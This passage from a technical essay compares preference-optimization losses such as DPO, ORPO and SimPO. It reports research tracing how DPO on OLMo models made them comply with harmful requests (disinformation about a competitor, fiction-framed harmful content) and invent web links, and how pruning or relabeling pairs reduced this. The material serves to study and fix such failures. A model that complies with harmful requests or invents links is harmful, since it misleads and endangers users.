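The terms for DPO and SimPO stay fixed during training, so they can change only the link weight. The terms for ORPO and DPOP depend on the trained model's own probabilities, so they also change the balance between the pushes on the two outputs. No value of β removes this difference.

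Richardson and colleagues then translate the losses into logical statements, which brings out another difference. Treat p(w) as the chance that "w is a good answer" is true, treat p(l) the same way, and assume that the two are independent. ORPO's margin is then the log of this ratio:

chance that only w is good / chance that only l is good

The ratio leaves out the cases where both outputs are good or neither is. A simpler baseline, SFT with an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected output, divides the same numerator by the probability of all other cases, including those two.

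Suppose the good answer's probability, p(w), is 0.6 and the bad answer's, p(l), is 0.2. ORPO's ratio is 0.48/0.08, or 6, and the baseline's is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. If the two probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.04, ORPO's ratio is still 6, but the baseline's drops to 0.24. Unlike ORPO's preference term, the baseline reflects the fall in the good answer's probability. It would also reflect a rise in both probabilities.

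At β = 1, this baseline is the preference part of ASFT, which had the lowest win rate in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table. So the loss that most directly penalizes the rejected output's own probability did worst on general quality. Its penalty also fades as that output becomes rare, so it doesn't strongly suppress rare text either.

### The same loss with different pairs

Changing the preference pairs can reverse what a model learns even when the loss stays the same. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) investigates a failure in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request also set a format, such as a 50-word limit.

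The researchers took prompts on which the model had changed from refusing to complying and averaged the difference between its internal activations for the two answers. They computed the same difference for the chosen and rejected answers in each of about 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how similar their difference was to that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

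They then changed the dataset and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on pairs at the top of the ranking | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping labels leaves every text and the loss itself unchanged. It did cost a little accuracy on math, while removing the pairs didn't.

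Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for such problems before training. They find the internal features that most distinguish chosen from rejected answers and use them to predict what the model will learn. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how behaviors changed. In Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs used for the Olmo 3 models, the method found chosen answers that complied with harmful requests framed as fiction. It also found a group of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO made models more willing to write both. Ai2, which develops Olmo, notes that tracing these behaviors to the data depended on public access to the individual pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipe.

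One of the remedies that Bhalla and colleagues tested changes the training objective by subtracting a score for an unwanted concept from the reward. In DPO, with a fixed score, this adds λ times the score difference between the chosen and rejected outputs to the margin. A pair whose chosen output shows more of the concept than the rejected one then gets a smaller link weight. Unlike a new link or contrast function, this correction depends on what the texts contain.

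Changing the training data doesn't remove every unwanted behavior. DPO on Dolci also taught models to invent web links, and the remedies only partly reversed this. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that after supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B, many behaviors came back even when the training data covered only coding or only reasoning. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model act as an assistant, and the behaviors come with that role. The main exception was refusal, on which filtering worked much better.

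### What open-model developers work on

The developers of Olmo 3 kept DPO and focused on the preference pairs. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes training the models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. According to slides from the RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, the developers added weak models to the pool that supplies answers and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

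According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is very good. An earlier recipe, Tülu 3, used GPT-4o to judge answers from a pool of 22 models. A simpler recipe uses no judge. It treats a 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also keeps DPO and changes the data instead. Its method generates many answers per prompt but collects labels only for the most informative comparisons. In its experiments, this made better use of a given number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

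### What a win rate can't register

These results support using a standard loss for general quality. They are much weaker evidence that losses are interchangeable for removing a behavior, because the large comparisons measured win rates, accuracy and sometimes KL divergence, none of which would reveal much about a rare output.

Suppose one loss eliminates a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers and another leaves its frequency unchanged. This difference can change a win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in any of these tests. The behavior has about an 8% chance of appearing at all in the 805 answers AlpacaEval 2 uses. Removing it while all other outputs keep their relative probabilities adds about 0.0001 to the KL divergence, which ranged from about 0.3 to 30 in the runs where Tang and colleagues could control it best.

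Researchers have found larger differences when they looked beyond average quality. Mouiche and Bahi's sequence gate disturbed unrelated texts much less than IPO did at the same gap. Models trained with REPO resisted adversarial prompts much better than those trained with DPO, though REPO also changed the parameters more.

Tuning for win rate can also remove the feature that makes a loss useful for suppression. At Cal-DPO's best β, 0.0003, the target for the rejected output is a drop of 1,667 log units, so the loss has no practical stopping point. None of the large comparisons tuned for fewer harmful answers or for the least damage to unrelated text. A developer who tuned for either might choose a very different β, at which the losses might no longer perform alike.
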